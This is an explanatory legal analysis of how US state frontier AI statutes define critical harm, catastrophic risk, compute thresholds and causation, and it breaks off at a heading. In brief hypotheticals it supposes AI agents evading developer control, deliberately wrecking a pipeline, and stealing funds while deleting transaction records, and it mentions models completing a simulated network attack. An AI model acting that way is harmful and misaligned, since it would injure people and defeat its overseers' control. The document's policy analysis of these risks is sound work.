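# Defining "critical harm" and "knowledge distillation" in AI statutes

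## How definitions decide what a frontier AI law covers

Frontier AI laws impose safety and disclosure duties on companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The laws are deliberately narrow, and their duties apply only to a particular combination of model, company and danger. Legislators define all three near the top of the statute. Changing a few words in those definitions can exempt a whole class of companies from the law, or bring one in, while leaving the duties as they are.

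New York is an unusually clear example because it enacted its law twice. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The original act defined "critical harm" (mass death or injury, or very large financial damage, that an AI model helps bring about in one of a few listed ways) and "knowledge distillation" (training a smaller model with the help of a larger one). In March 2026, Hochul signed a replacement, the amended RAISE Act, which contains neither term and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

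The two definitions are no longer law, so a company preparing for 2027 can leave them aside. People who draft or interpret frontier AI laws have more reason to read them. The definition of critical harm set out in detail how closely a developer's conduct had to be connected to a disaster, and the distillation clause was meant to cover small models that acquire the abilities of large ones. The amended Act has a shorter causation test and no clause specifically on distilled models.

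### Training compute and the frontier model

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the model text or other data, measures the error in its output and adjusts the numbers slightly. Each addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of operations is the model's training compute. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 operations.

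Legislators in both California and New York chose that figure, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, as the threshold. It counts total operations, regardless of how fast they are performed. A single chip sustaining 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach it, while ten thousand such chips would take under four months.

In the amended RAISE Act, a "frontier model" is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A "foundation model" is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A system built only to forecast the weather would probably not qualify, however much computing its training took.

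The original Act had a price test instead of a generality requirement. The compute used to train the model had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. A training run just over the compute line of 10^26 operations takes about 28 million chip-hours at 10^15 operations a second. If chips of that speed rent for less than $3.60 an hour, the run costs less than $100 million, and the original Act would not have covered the model. As prices fell, the Act would have excluded more and more models above the compute line.

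Legislators care about what a model can do, and they use training compute as a proxy because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

### The gates

The definitions work as a series of gates. A company that does not qualify at one of them owes nothing that lies behind it.

The amended Act first requires a frontier model that is developed, deployed or operated in New York (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The count of training computations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further rounds of training after the main one), so a model can cross the frontier-model threshold after its original training run has ended, as the law firm Cooley points out in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

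A "frontier developer" is a person or company that has trained a frontier model, or has started training a model and intends to use enough compute for it to qualify as one, so the label can apply before the model is finished. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only use, host, license or build on other people's models are not frontier developers, so the definition excludes nearly every business that uses AI.

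There must also be a risk or event of the kind the statute defines. "Catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will materially contribute to very large harm in a single incident, through one of three pathways: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or certain crimes that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The statute requires both the scale of harm and one of these pathways. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* joins them all with "or", which makes the definition much broader than the statute's, since a model's unsupervised theft of fifty dollars would then be a catastrophic risk.

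A developer has duties only if it meets these definitions, and its duties depend on which ones it meets. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, even if no danger is apparent, and must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. Only large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

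A hospital chain that ran a triage chatbot on a rented frontier model would not be a developer and would have no duties under this Act, even if the chatbot's advice killed a patient. A laboratory that trained a biology model with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall below the compute threshold for a frontier model, even if the model were very good at designing pathogens. A start-up that had spent $150 million on computing to train one frontier model, and had revenue of $40 million, would be a frontier developer but not a large one. It would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but would not need a framework.

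The start-up would have borne every duty under the original Act, which used a developer's total compute spending on frontier models as its test. That total can only rise, whereas the amended Act uses revenue, so a company can drop out of the large class after a bad year. The amended Act also lets the attorney general seek civil penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations, but only against large frontier developers. The start-up still has reporting duties, but that clause sets no fine for breaching them. A separate clause sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for operating a "large frontier model" without filing a disclosure statement, but the Act doesn't define that term.

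| Gate | Original RAISE Act | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Model | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute cost, or a costly enough distilled version of such a model | Foundation model with more than 10^26 operations |
| Developer | At least one frontier model and over $100 million in total compute cost | Any frontier developer, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
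| Risk or event | Critical harm; safety incident | Catastrophic risk; critical safety incident |
| Main duties | Safety protocol, incident reports, no deployment at unreasonable risk | Risk framework, transparency reports, incident reports |

### Rules and standards

Drafters can write the conditions that trigger a legal requirement as rules or as standards. A rule fixes the test in advance, such as whether training a model took more than 10^26 operations, while a standard leaves judgment to the person who applies it. The original Act, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), included a far-reaching standard. It prohibited large developers from deploying any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it gave no figure at which a risk became unreasonable.

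Rules are easy to apply and plan for, which also makes them easy to avoid. For example, a developer can stay under a threshold of 10^26 operations by stopping training at 9.9 × 10^25. Standards are harder to avoid, but a developer may not learn that it has violated one until the attorney general sues.

Most of the definitions in these laws combine rules with standards. The definition of catastrophic risk includes a threshold number of victims, which is a rule, and requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material", which is a standard. The standard will probably decide most disputes about risk, because the victims of a future disaster can't be counted in advance.

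### From SB 1047 to the amended RAISE Act

The governors of California and New York have each complained about a frontier AI bill, from nearly opposite directions.

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, also used the term "critical harm". It would have covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, and derivatives in which a third party had invested $10 million or more, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that developers would have had to be able to switch off models under their control and submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In the Office of the Governor of California's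 *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he made a classic objection to rules, that a numerical threshold may not match the danger. He questioned whether the threshold should be based on cost and computation rather than a system's actual risks, and warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones or more so.

New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, with a Senate vote of 58 to 1, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. While the bill waited for Hochul, California tried again with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom approved it on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), a year to the day after the veto. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, but the consequences of crossing it are milder, since developers mainly have to publish and report. Newsom's worry about small models is reflected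 in a non-binding legislative finding that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and may then need further legislation (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

Hochul received the New York bill on 9 December 2025 and signed it ten days later. In her approval message, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed it anyway because legislators had agreed to change it. *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (MultiState, 2026) explains the state's settled practice for this: the governor signs the bill as passed, and legislative leaders introduce a second bill, the "chapter amendment", with the agreed changes. In this case, the changes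 amounted to a new statute. According to City & State New York (2025), Hochul had opened negotiations with a proposal nearly identical to California's SB 53. The agreed text used that law as its base.

The removal of the definitions of "critical harm" and "knowledge distillation" is only weak evidence that either was badly drafted. Hochul objected to broad obligations and singled out neither term. Negotiators dropped both when they replaced most of the text with that of California's SB 53, which uses neither.

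The replacement bill, S8828, passed the Senate on 28 January 2026 and the Assembly on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Illinois followed with its own frontier AI law, SB 315, in July 2026.

Commentary on "the RAISE Act" needs careful reading because the name covers two enacted texts and earlier drafts. Cooley attributes an annual audit requirement and a whistleblower section to the original Act, but the text that Hochul signed in December has neither. MultiState explains that legislators had already removed both. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by another law firm, Wiley Rein, lists the compute threshold among the additions of March 2026, though the original Act had the same threshold.

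### Eight days in March

The original Act was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March 2026, counting from 19 December 2025. The replacement reached Hochul the next day, 20 March, and became law on 27 March. The original Act was therefore formally in force for eight days, from 19 to 26 March.

The official record supports this reading. The New York State Senate's *Severability* (2025), the state's statute page for one section of the original Act, carries the note "Effective March 19, 2026", and Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force*, a policy tracker entry, gives the same date. However, the New York State Assembly's *New Laws Taking Effect* (2026), a list for March, includes three other laws dated 19 March and omits this one, possibly because its compilers expected the replacement to arrive in time. The omission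 cannot postpone the Act, because the list is only an information sheet.

S8828 postponed the original Act, but only from the day S8828 was signed. One section took effect immediately and moved the Act's starting date to 1 January 2027. The old article's repeal and the new article both take effect on that date, so the original text has been out of force since 27 March and will be repealed on the day it would have come back into force.

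S8828 does not address the eight days that had already passed. A large developer that released a frontier model on 23 March 2026 was, on paper, subject to the ban on unreasonable risk of critical harm, with a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation. It is unsettled whether the attorney general could still sue that developer for violating the ban.

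## How many deaths or dollars make a harm critical

The ban that was briefly in force in March 2026 applied only to an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The definition of that term begins with a severity threshold of 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damages. The law does not cover a harm below both figures, whichever of the listed pathways led to it.

Legislators have moved this threshold several times since 2024. California's vetoed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), set a dollar figure for damage, but for people it used only the phrase "mass casualties". New York's drafters replaced the phrase with a number. California's next bill, SB 53, used nearly the same number in its July 2025 draft, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB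 53* (2025). Legislators then halved the number of people in the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), part of the amended RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, repeat California's threshold almost word for word.

The table also includes a failed Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). It would have used a definition of critical harm to limit developers' liability.

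| Text | People dead or seriously injured | Money | Events that count together | Fall in share value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties", undefined | At least $500 million in damage | For cyberattacks, one attack or a series | No rule |
| Original RAISE Act | 100 or more | At least $1 billion in "damages to rights in money or property" | No limit | No rule |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion in damage to the same rights | "A single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | No rule |
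| SB 53 as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | A single incident | Does not count |
| Amended RAISE Act | More than 50 | As in SB 53 | A single incident | Does not count |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 | As in SB 53 | A single incident | Does not count |
| Illinois SB 3444 (not enacted) | 100 or more | At least $1 billion in "damages to rights in property" | No limit | No rule |

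### Counting people

All three enacted laws count deaths and serious injuries together. A chemical attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 31 would meet the threshold, with a total of 51, and so would one that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody. Summaries tend to omit the injured. For example, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a second staff analysis prepared for a hearing on 11 September 2025, gives the test in its synopsis as "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage".

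The original RAISE Act's casualty threshold for critical harm was 100 deaths and serious injuries combined, so 51 serious injuries would have fallen well short and 99 deaths would have fallen one short. But an attack that kills 99 people will usually seriously injure at least one more, which would have met the threshold. Under SB 1047, 99 deaths would almost certainly have counted as mass casualties, while it would have been debatable whether 51 serious injuries did. The amended RAISE Act has a broader casualty threshold than the original, though its duties are lighter.

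None of the three enacted laws defines "serious injury", so it is unclear which injuries count toward the threshold. New York courts could look to other state statutes, but those differ. The state's Insurance Law counts any fracture as a serious injury in claims over car accidents, while its Penal Law reserves "serious physical injury" for injuries that, for example, create a substantial risk of death or cause lasting disfigurement. In a case with exactly 51 victims, a developer could bring the count below the threshold by showing that one of them had a lesser injury.

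### What goes into the billion

SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 all count damage to or loss of property, which they define as "tangible or intangible property". That should cover a bank balance or a trade secret as well as a wrecked electrical transformer.

Losses that are not tied to a particular piece of property are harder to classify. Suppose a model carries out a cyberattack that shuts down a card-payment network for three days. Engineers spend $40 million on repairs, and shops lose $3 billion in sales. The repairs probably count, but a court might well refuse to treat income from sales that never happened as property. The attorney general would have had a somewhat better argument for counting the lost sales under the original RAISE Act's phrase, "damages to rights in money or property", because "damages" is the ordinary legal word for compensation and can include lost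 profits.

All three laws exclude "loss of value of equity," meaning a fall in the value of a company's shares. New York puts the rule in its own section, *Loss of equity* (New York State Senate, 2026). Illinois includes it with the penalties, and California repeats it in SB 53's chapter on whistleblower protections, in *California § 1107.2* (Counsel Stack, 2025). If thieves used a model to steal $300 million from a listed company and its shares then lost $4 billion in value, only the $300 million would count. The exclusion makes sense because share prices move for many reasons, and counting the fall would also count the stolen $300 million twice.

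The enacted exclusion takes share losses out of the damage total but still counts the rest of the harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists it among changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", but describes it more broadly, as an exemption for risks that would result in a loss of equity value. An exemption that broad would leave the law covering almost nothing, since almost any disaster lowers some company's share price. The enacted exclusion also applies only to equity. If an attack on a cryptocurrency exchange cut $1.5 billion from the market value of a token that was not a share in anything, the exclusion would not apply, and a court would have to decide whether a fall in price is a loss of property.

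SB 1047's dollar amounts would have risen with inflation from 2026, whereas the laws enacted later fix the figure at $1 billion. At 3 per cent annual inflation, $1 billion in ten years will buy what about $744 million buys now, so these laws will gradually cover smaller harms. For weapons, SB 1047 also had no dollar threshold as an alternative to casualties. A radiological bomb that injured few people but caused $10 billion of contamination in a city centre would have qualified only through a catch-all for "other grave harms" of "comparable severity". Under the enacted laws, the property damage would be enough.

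### Forty thousand thefts

Suppose a criminal builds a fraud tool on a frontier model and lets it run unsupervised for eight months. It tricks 40,000 people into sending it an average of $30,000 each, for a total of $1.2 billion. SB 53 and the laws that copy it list theft by false pretence as a crime that counts, so the only question is whether this is one billion-dollar harm or 40,000 small ones.

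The total would have counted under the original RAISE Act, whose definition did not require the losses to come from one event. SB 53's July draft would also have covered the thefts, because they fit its phrase "scheme, or course of conduct". The enacted wording refers only to "a single incident", a term that none of the three laws defines.

A developer would argue that each theft is its own incident. The drafting history helps that argument considerably, because California's legislators removed broader wording from the bill. The attorney general could cite the statute's phrase "engaging in conduct" and answer that the incident is the model's conduct, which can go on for months. The developer probably has the better case, but it would be weaker if the tool had emptied 40,000 accounts over one weekend through a flaw in one bank's software, because most people would call that a single incident.

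A June 2024 version of California's SB 1047, reproduced in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), already had wording for this problem. It covered damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure "in a single incident or over multiple related incidents". This would have caused disputes over what counted as "related", but it would have let a court add up the proceeds of one operation.

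The gap matters because online crime consists mostly of small losses. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites FBI figures for 2024 of $16.6 billion in reported losses from 859,532 complaints. The average loss was about $19,300 a complaint, so it would take some 52,000 average complaints to pass the $1 billion threshold, even though the year's total was more than sixteen times that amount.

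"Arising from a single incident" probably limits deaths as well as property damage. The phrase comes straight after the property damage, so one could read it as limiting only that, which would allow 60 deaths in 60 separate poisonings to be added together. But the list of covered dangers depends grammatically on the same phrase, so under that reading the list would not apply to deaths either, and a court is unlikely to accept that.

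### When a broad definition favours the developer

Companies normally want a narrow definition of critical harm because it triggers duties, but under Illinois SB 3444 it would have triggered immunity. A developer, even a careless one, "shall not be held liable for critical harms" under the bill unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had followed the protocol.

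Under SB 3444, reaching the threshold would have protected the developer from lawsuits. Victims of a disaster that killed or seriously injured 99 people could have sued a careless developer in the ordinary way, but with one more victim, none of them could have. Neither SB 3444 nor the original RAISE Act required the harm to come from a single incident, which made the RAISE Act stricter but would have made SB 3444 more generous to companies. In the fraud case, the $1.2 billion total would have been a critical harm, and all 40,000 victims might have lost their claims against the developer. SB 3444 also listed more crimes than New York's act, including offenses of ordinary negligence, where the original RAISE Act required at least gross negligence. Each added offense would have extended the developer's protection.

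OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, but the bill never left committee. The Illinois General Assembly's status page, *SB3444* (2026), lists four extensions of the committee deadline and then, on 22 May 2026, the bill's return to the Assignments committee, where it had started. Illinois did enact SB 315, which expressly preserves rights and remedies under existing law.

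### Where the figures came from

None of SB 53's sixteen legislative findings explains why the threshold is 50 people or $1 billion. The September committee analysis lists the ways legislators had narrowed the bill since July, but omits that they had also broadened it by halving the number of victims required. They may have traded the lower number for the narrower single-incident wording, but that is a guess.

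The agreement between three states adds little support for the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that Illinois defines catastrophic risk consistently with California and New York, which is convenient for companies that operate in all three. But New York took its definition from California, and the Illinois text is nearly identical, so it looks like California chose the figures and the other two copied them. California also uses the figures in SB 53's whistleblower chapter (Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*), where they apply to risks from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below the compute threshold.

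Companies have set very different thresholds for themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If "thousands" begins at 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at $200 billion, OpenAI's thresholds are about 40 times the statutory number of people and 200 times the statutory dollar amount.

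A cyberattack that destroyed $20 billion of property would be far above the legal threshold but far below OpenAI's. OpenAI can legally set a higher threshold of its own, but its published framework must also cover catastrophic risk as the statutes define it. The difference may not matter much for biological weapons, because a model that could help someone kill thousands could also help someone kill 51, and the same safeguards would apply. But cyberattacks that cost $2 billion are presumably much more common than ones that cost $200 billion, and safeguards designed for the larger attacks could miss the smaller ones.

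### Severity without probability

The original RAISE Act defined a harm and addressed its likelihood separately, in the ban on "unreasonable risk". SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act include likelihood in the definition itself, with the words "foreseeable and material risk". The statutes specify how bad the harm must be but not how likely.

Four hypothetical models could each cause one particular attack through a listed pathway. The example assumes that the chance of that attack in a given year is known.

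| Model | Chance in a year | Victims if it happens | Average victims per year | Above 50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10 | 60 | 6 | Yes |
| B | 1 in 10,000 | 60 | 0.006 | Yes |
| C | 1 in 10 million | 60 | 0.000006 | Yes |
| D | 9 in 10 | 40 | 36 | No |

The severity threshold excludes only model D's attack, although D would hurt more people on average than the other three models combined. Models A, B and C all pass the threshold, so their cases depend on whether the risk is "material". Nearly everyone would call A's risk material, and hardly anyone would call C's material. Reasonable people could disagree about B, and the statutes don't provide a way to resolve the disagreement.

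Small risks also add up across companies. If ten developers each ran an independent risk of 1 in 1,000 a year of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in ten years would be about 9.5 per cent, even though each developer could sincerely say that its own risk was immaterial.

In practice, developers decide how much risk counts as material. A large frontier developer must describe in its framework the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but the statutes do not require those thresholds to include a probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, as both a probability and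 a severity. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The scores cover only what the companies had put in writing. Actual practice may be better, but outsiders can judge what a company treats as material only from its written commitments.

Anterola and colleagues propose a way to supply the missing number. In July 2026 they argued that thresholds for misuse should rest on expected harm, the average harm a model would add in a year. For each type of attack they multiply three quantities:

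expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI, add up the harm from different types of attack, and adjust for how widely the developer has released the model. This measure does capture the fraud tool. If the tool made 400,000 attempts in a year, one in ten succeeded and each success brought in $30,000, the expected harm would be $1.2 billion, the same as for a single certain theft of that size.

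The inputs are hard to find. Under their central assumptions for cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues calculate that a developer would have to cut access to about 1.5 per cent of the level of a public release to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. That implies roughly $67 billion of added harm from a full public release. But the result scales with an estimate of worldwide cybercrime losses, $500 billion a year, whose 90 per cent interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that interval, the added harm ranges from about $13 billion to $133 billion. The researchers acknowledge that the other inputs are their own assumptions and that an annual total is different from SB 53's single incident. Still, an assumption about success rates gives an auditor something specific to challenge, which the word "material" alone does not.

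Expected harm also has a drawback as a legal test, because it treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of 60,000 deaths as equal to 60 certain deaths. Legislators who write laws about catastrophes may reasonably fear the first much more.

For cyberattacks, the proposal's lowest trigger for extra safeguards is a model's ability to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network within a fixed computing budget, so the proposal does not depend on the dollar estimate. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. For biological weapons, where the count of dead and seriously injured matters most, the researchers found too little evidence to support any number.

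## Causation and the list of covered dangers

The definitions also require a causal link between the harm and the developer, and they cover only a few kinds of danger, so a disaster that kills thousands of people can still fall outside these laws.

Under the original RAISE Act, a harm was critical only if a large developer had "caused or materially enabled" it by using, storing or releasing a frontier model. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act refer instead to a risk that the developer's activities "will materially contribute to" the harm. None of the three laws defines the phrase it uses.

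To enable something usually means to make it possible. Suppose a chemist who already knows how to make a nerve agent uses a model to finish the job in five weeks instead of eight. The model contributed to the attack, but the chemist would have succeeded without it, so the developer could argue that it enabled nothing. The newer wording fits this case better, which helps the attorney general. The difference is probably small, because both phrases depend on the word "materially", and saving three weeks may not be material under either. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* paraphrases SB 53 as covering a risk that a model "will result in" deaths, which would be a stricter test than the actual one.

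Legislators also changed the list of ways a developer might cause harm. The March 2025 draft of the RAISE Act included the "creation" of a model, but they removed that word in June. Under the June version, if a model had escaped its developer's systems during training, the developer could have argued that it had created the model but not yet used or released it. The attorney general could have replied that the developer was at least storing the model. The amended Act covers "development", so developers can no longer use that defence.

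### When a person does the harm

Many of the disasters these laws are meant to prevent involve a person who deliberately uses a model to hurt others. In ordinary negligence law, that person's crime can break the causal chain between a company's carelessness and the victims' injuries, unless the company should have foreseen the crime. The original RAISE Act had its own version of this doctrine, which legislators rewrote just before they passed the bill.

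Under the March 2025 draft published by the New York State Senate, harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" counted only if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely for the actor to inflict such harm". This test compared the world with the model to the world without it, so the developer's precautions were irrelevant. A company whose model cut the time needed to build a weapon from two years to two months would have met the test even if it had used the best safeguards available. "Substantially" may also apply only to "easier", in which case any increase in likelihood would have been enough.

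That wording was still in the 3 June version. Plural Policy's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* (2025), a bill tracker entry, dates the next version to 9 June, three days before both houses passed it. That final text required the attorney general to establish three things about a harm that a person inflicted.

The developer's activities had to be "a substantial factor in bringing about the harm". New York juries already apply this standard in negligence cases. It excludes trivial contributions but does not require the model to be the main cause, so on this point the new clause was not much harder to satisfy than the draft.

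The person's conduct also had to be "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of the developer's activities". "Probable" is hard to apply. Suppose 200 million people use a model, and each independently has a 1 in 67 million chance of trying to build a weapon with it. Any particular user is very unlikely to try, but the chance that at least one of them will is about 95 per cent. A developer would ask the court to consider the probability for the individual attacker, and the attorney general would ask it to consider the probability across the whole user base. The developer's own safety tests could be important evidence. If it had published a warning that its model could help a novice make a pathogen, it would find it hard to claim later that nobody could have foreseen this. Unfortunately, that gives developers a reason to test less or publish less.

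Finally, the conduct had to be something that reasonable measures could have prevented or mitigated, through "alternative design, or security measures, or safety protocols". This was the biggest change in developers' favour. It resembles the product liability rule that someone suing over a dangerous design generally has to show that a safer one was feasible. A developer that had already done everything reasonable could not be responsible for a critical harm that a person inflicted, however much its model had helped.

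The preventability condition could exempt the most dangerous models from the original Act's ban on deployment at an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". If no reasonable safeguard could stop people from misusing a model, the resulting deaths would not be critical harm, and the ban would not apply. The attorney general would have to answer that keeping the model off the market was itself a reasonable security measure. That is a fair reading, and the ban would not cover such models without it, but the clause does not mention withholding a model. The question would matter most for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can retrain them to remove the safeguards and the developer cannot take them back.

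The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, summarised the definition in *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025) as "if you trigger this provision you screwed up". That is about right for harms that people inflict, so reporting one would have come close to admitting that the developer could have prevented it. This would have been awkward for developers because the bill required them to report a known critical harm within 72 hours.

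The amended Act has no intervening-actor clause. The risk must be foreseeable but need not be preventable, so a developer must assess even dangers it cannot reduce. This change helps the attorney general, and it suits a law that mostly requires companies to describe and report risks, because officials have good reason to want to know about dangers that nobody knows how to prevent. A requirement of fault made more sense in the original Act, which could prohibit a deployment.

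### What the model has to do

The harm must also occur in one of the listed ways. The table compares the lists. "CBRN" means chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. The first row follows AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an archived copy of the vetoed bill. The July draft of SB 53 is from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *CalCompute* (2025).

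| Text | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Crimes by a model | Evading control | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Creation or use of a CBRN weapon | On critical infrastructure, if the model conducts the attack or gives "precise instructions" | Any that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence, with "limited" human oversight | No | Yes |
| RAISE Act, March 2025 draft | Creation or use of a CBRN weapon | Only as a crime by a model | As in SB 1047, with "limited human intervention" | No | No |
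| Original RAISE Act | Creation or use of a CBRN weapon | Only as a crime by a model | As in SB 1047, with "no meaningful human intervention" | No | No |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon | If the model conducts or assists in the attack | Extortion, theft, and serious or violent felonies, with "limited human intervention" | Yes | No |
| SB 53 as enacted; amended RAISE Act | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon | Only with no meaningful human oversight | Murder, assault, extortion and theft, with no meaningful human oversight | Yes | No |

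The newer laws are narrower on weapons. The original RAISE Act covered the creation or use of a weapon that a frontier model had materially enabled, whatever kind of help the model gave. The amended Act requires "expert-level assistance", which it does not define. A novice might gain more from patient, undergraduate-level teaching than from a specialist's advice, and a developer could argue that such teaching is not "expert-level".

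The list of crimes is narrower too. The original Act covered crimes across New York's Penal Law, including manslaughter, arson and criminal damage. Suppose an unsupervised agent (a model that carries out tasks using software tools) runs an oil pipeline and deliberately wrecks it by opening and closing valves it has permission to operate, causing $2 billion in damage. A person who did this would be guilty of a serious property crime, so the original Act would have covered it. The amended Act might not, because the agent has stolen nothing and it is doubtful that misusing valves it was allowed to operate is a "cyberattack", which the Act also leaves undefined.

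The attorney general would probably turn to the third pathway, "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which requires neither a crime nor the absence of human oversight. It could become the broadest of the three, since an agent that disobeys its operator has arguably evaded control. But "evading" suggests more than a malfunction, and a developer would say that an agent was still under control if its operator could have switched it off at any time.

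The amount of human involvement matters a great deal for the other conduct. In June 2025, New York's legislators replaced "limited human intervention" with "no meaningful human intervention", which helped developers. The amended Act goes further and requires "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If someone watches an agent closely but never steps in, the original Act could still have covered that agent, but the amended Act probably doesn't, because the person is overseeing it.

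### Crimes without a guilty mind

Most serious crimes require a mental state as well as an act. For example, someone who takes another person's suitcase does not commit theft if they think it is their own. It is unclear whether an AI model can intend anything in the legal sense, so a law that covered only "crimes committed by a model" might cover nothing.

Legislators tried to spare courts from deciding what a model was thinking by asking how the law would treat a human who did the same thing. The original RAISE Act covered conduct that "would, if committed by a human, constitute a crime" requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The amended Act uses a similar hypothetical for its four named crimes. Courts must still decide what to assume about the hypothetical human.

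Suppose an unsupervised agent fills prescriptions for a hospital chain. It reads micrograms as milligrams, and 120 patients die. One approach is to imagine a human who gave the same doses with a murderer's intent. Nearly any fatal accident would then count as murder. A June 2024 version of California's SB 1047 comes close to this approach, because it refers to conduct by "a human with the requisite mental state".

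The other approach is to imagine a human who behaved as the agent did and infer their state of mind from that behaviour, as juries do with real defendants. A pharmacist who misread the units might be criminally negligent but would not be a murderer. The deaths could then have been critical harm under the original Act. Under the amended Act they would not be murder, but the attorney general could argue that they were assault, which in New York includes reckless and some negligent injuries. California defines assault as an attempt to injure someone violently, so the word probably covers less in SB 53.

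The second approach is better because it separates accidents from conduct that looks deliberate. The drafting history slightly supports it, since the final version of SB 1047 and both versions of the RAISE Act omit the phrase about the requisite mental state. The approach also gives investigators specific conduct to look for. If an agent drained accounts and then deleted the transaction records, as a thief would, investigators could use its logs to prove it.

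Developers often test agents in simulated environments, so some cases would still be hard to judge. An agent might move real money while its written reasoning treats the task as a simulation. A human who sincerely believed the task was a simulation would not intend to steal, and a court would have to decide whether the imaginary human shares the agent's mistake.

The original Act's list of mental states also fits New York law poorly. The Penal Law recognises intention, knowledge, recklessness and criminal negligence. The Act left out knowledge and used "gross negligence", which is not one of the four. A court would probably have read "gross negligence" as criminal negligence and included crimes that require knowledge, since they are more blameworthy than crimes of recklessness. But a developer could have argued that the Act did not cover offences such as knowingly using a computer without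 permission.

The clause belonged to a definition that set which harms the Act's duties concerned. The Act gave victims no new right to sue and left other liability law unchanged. One reader who commented on Mowshowitz's post read too much into the clause, taking it as a sign that companies should answer for crimes their models commit, so that nobody escapes liability by pointing out that an AI has no intentions.

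### Information that anyone could find

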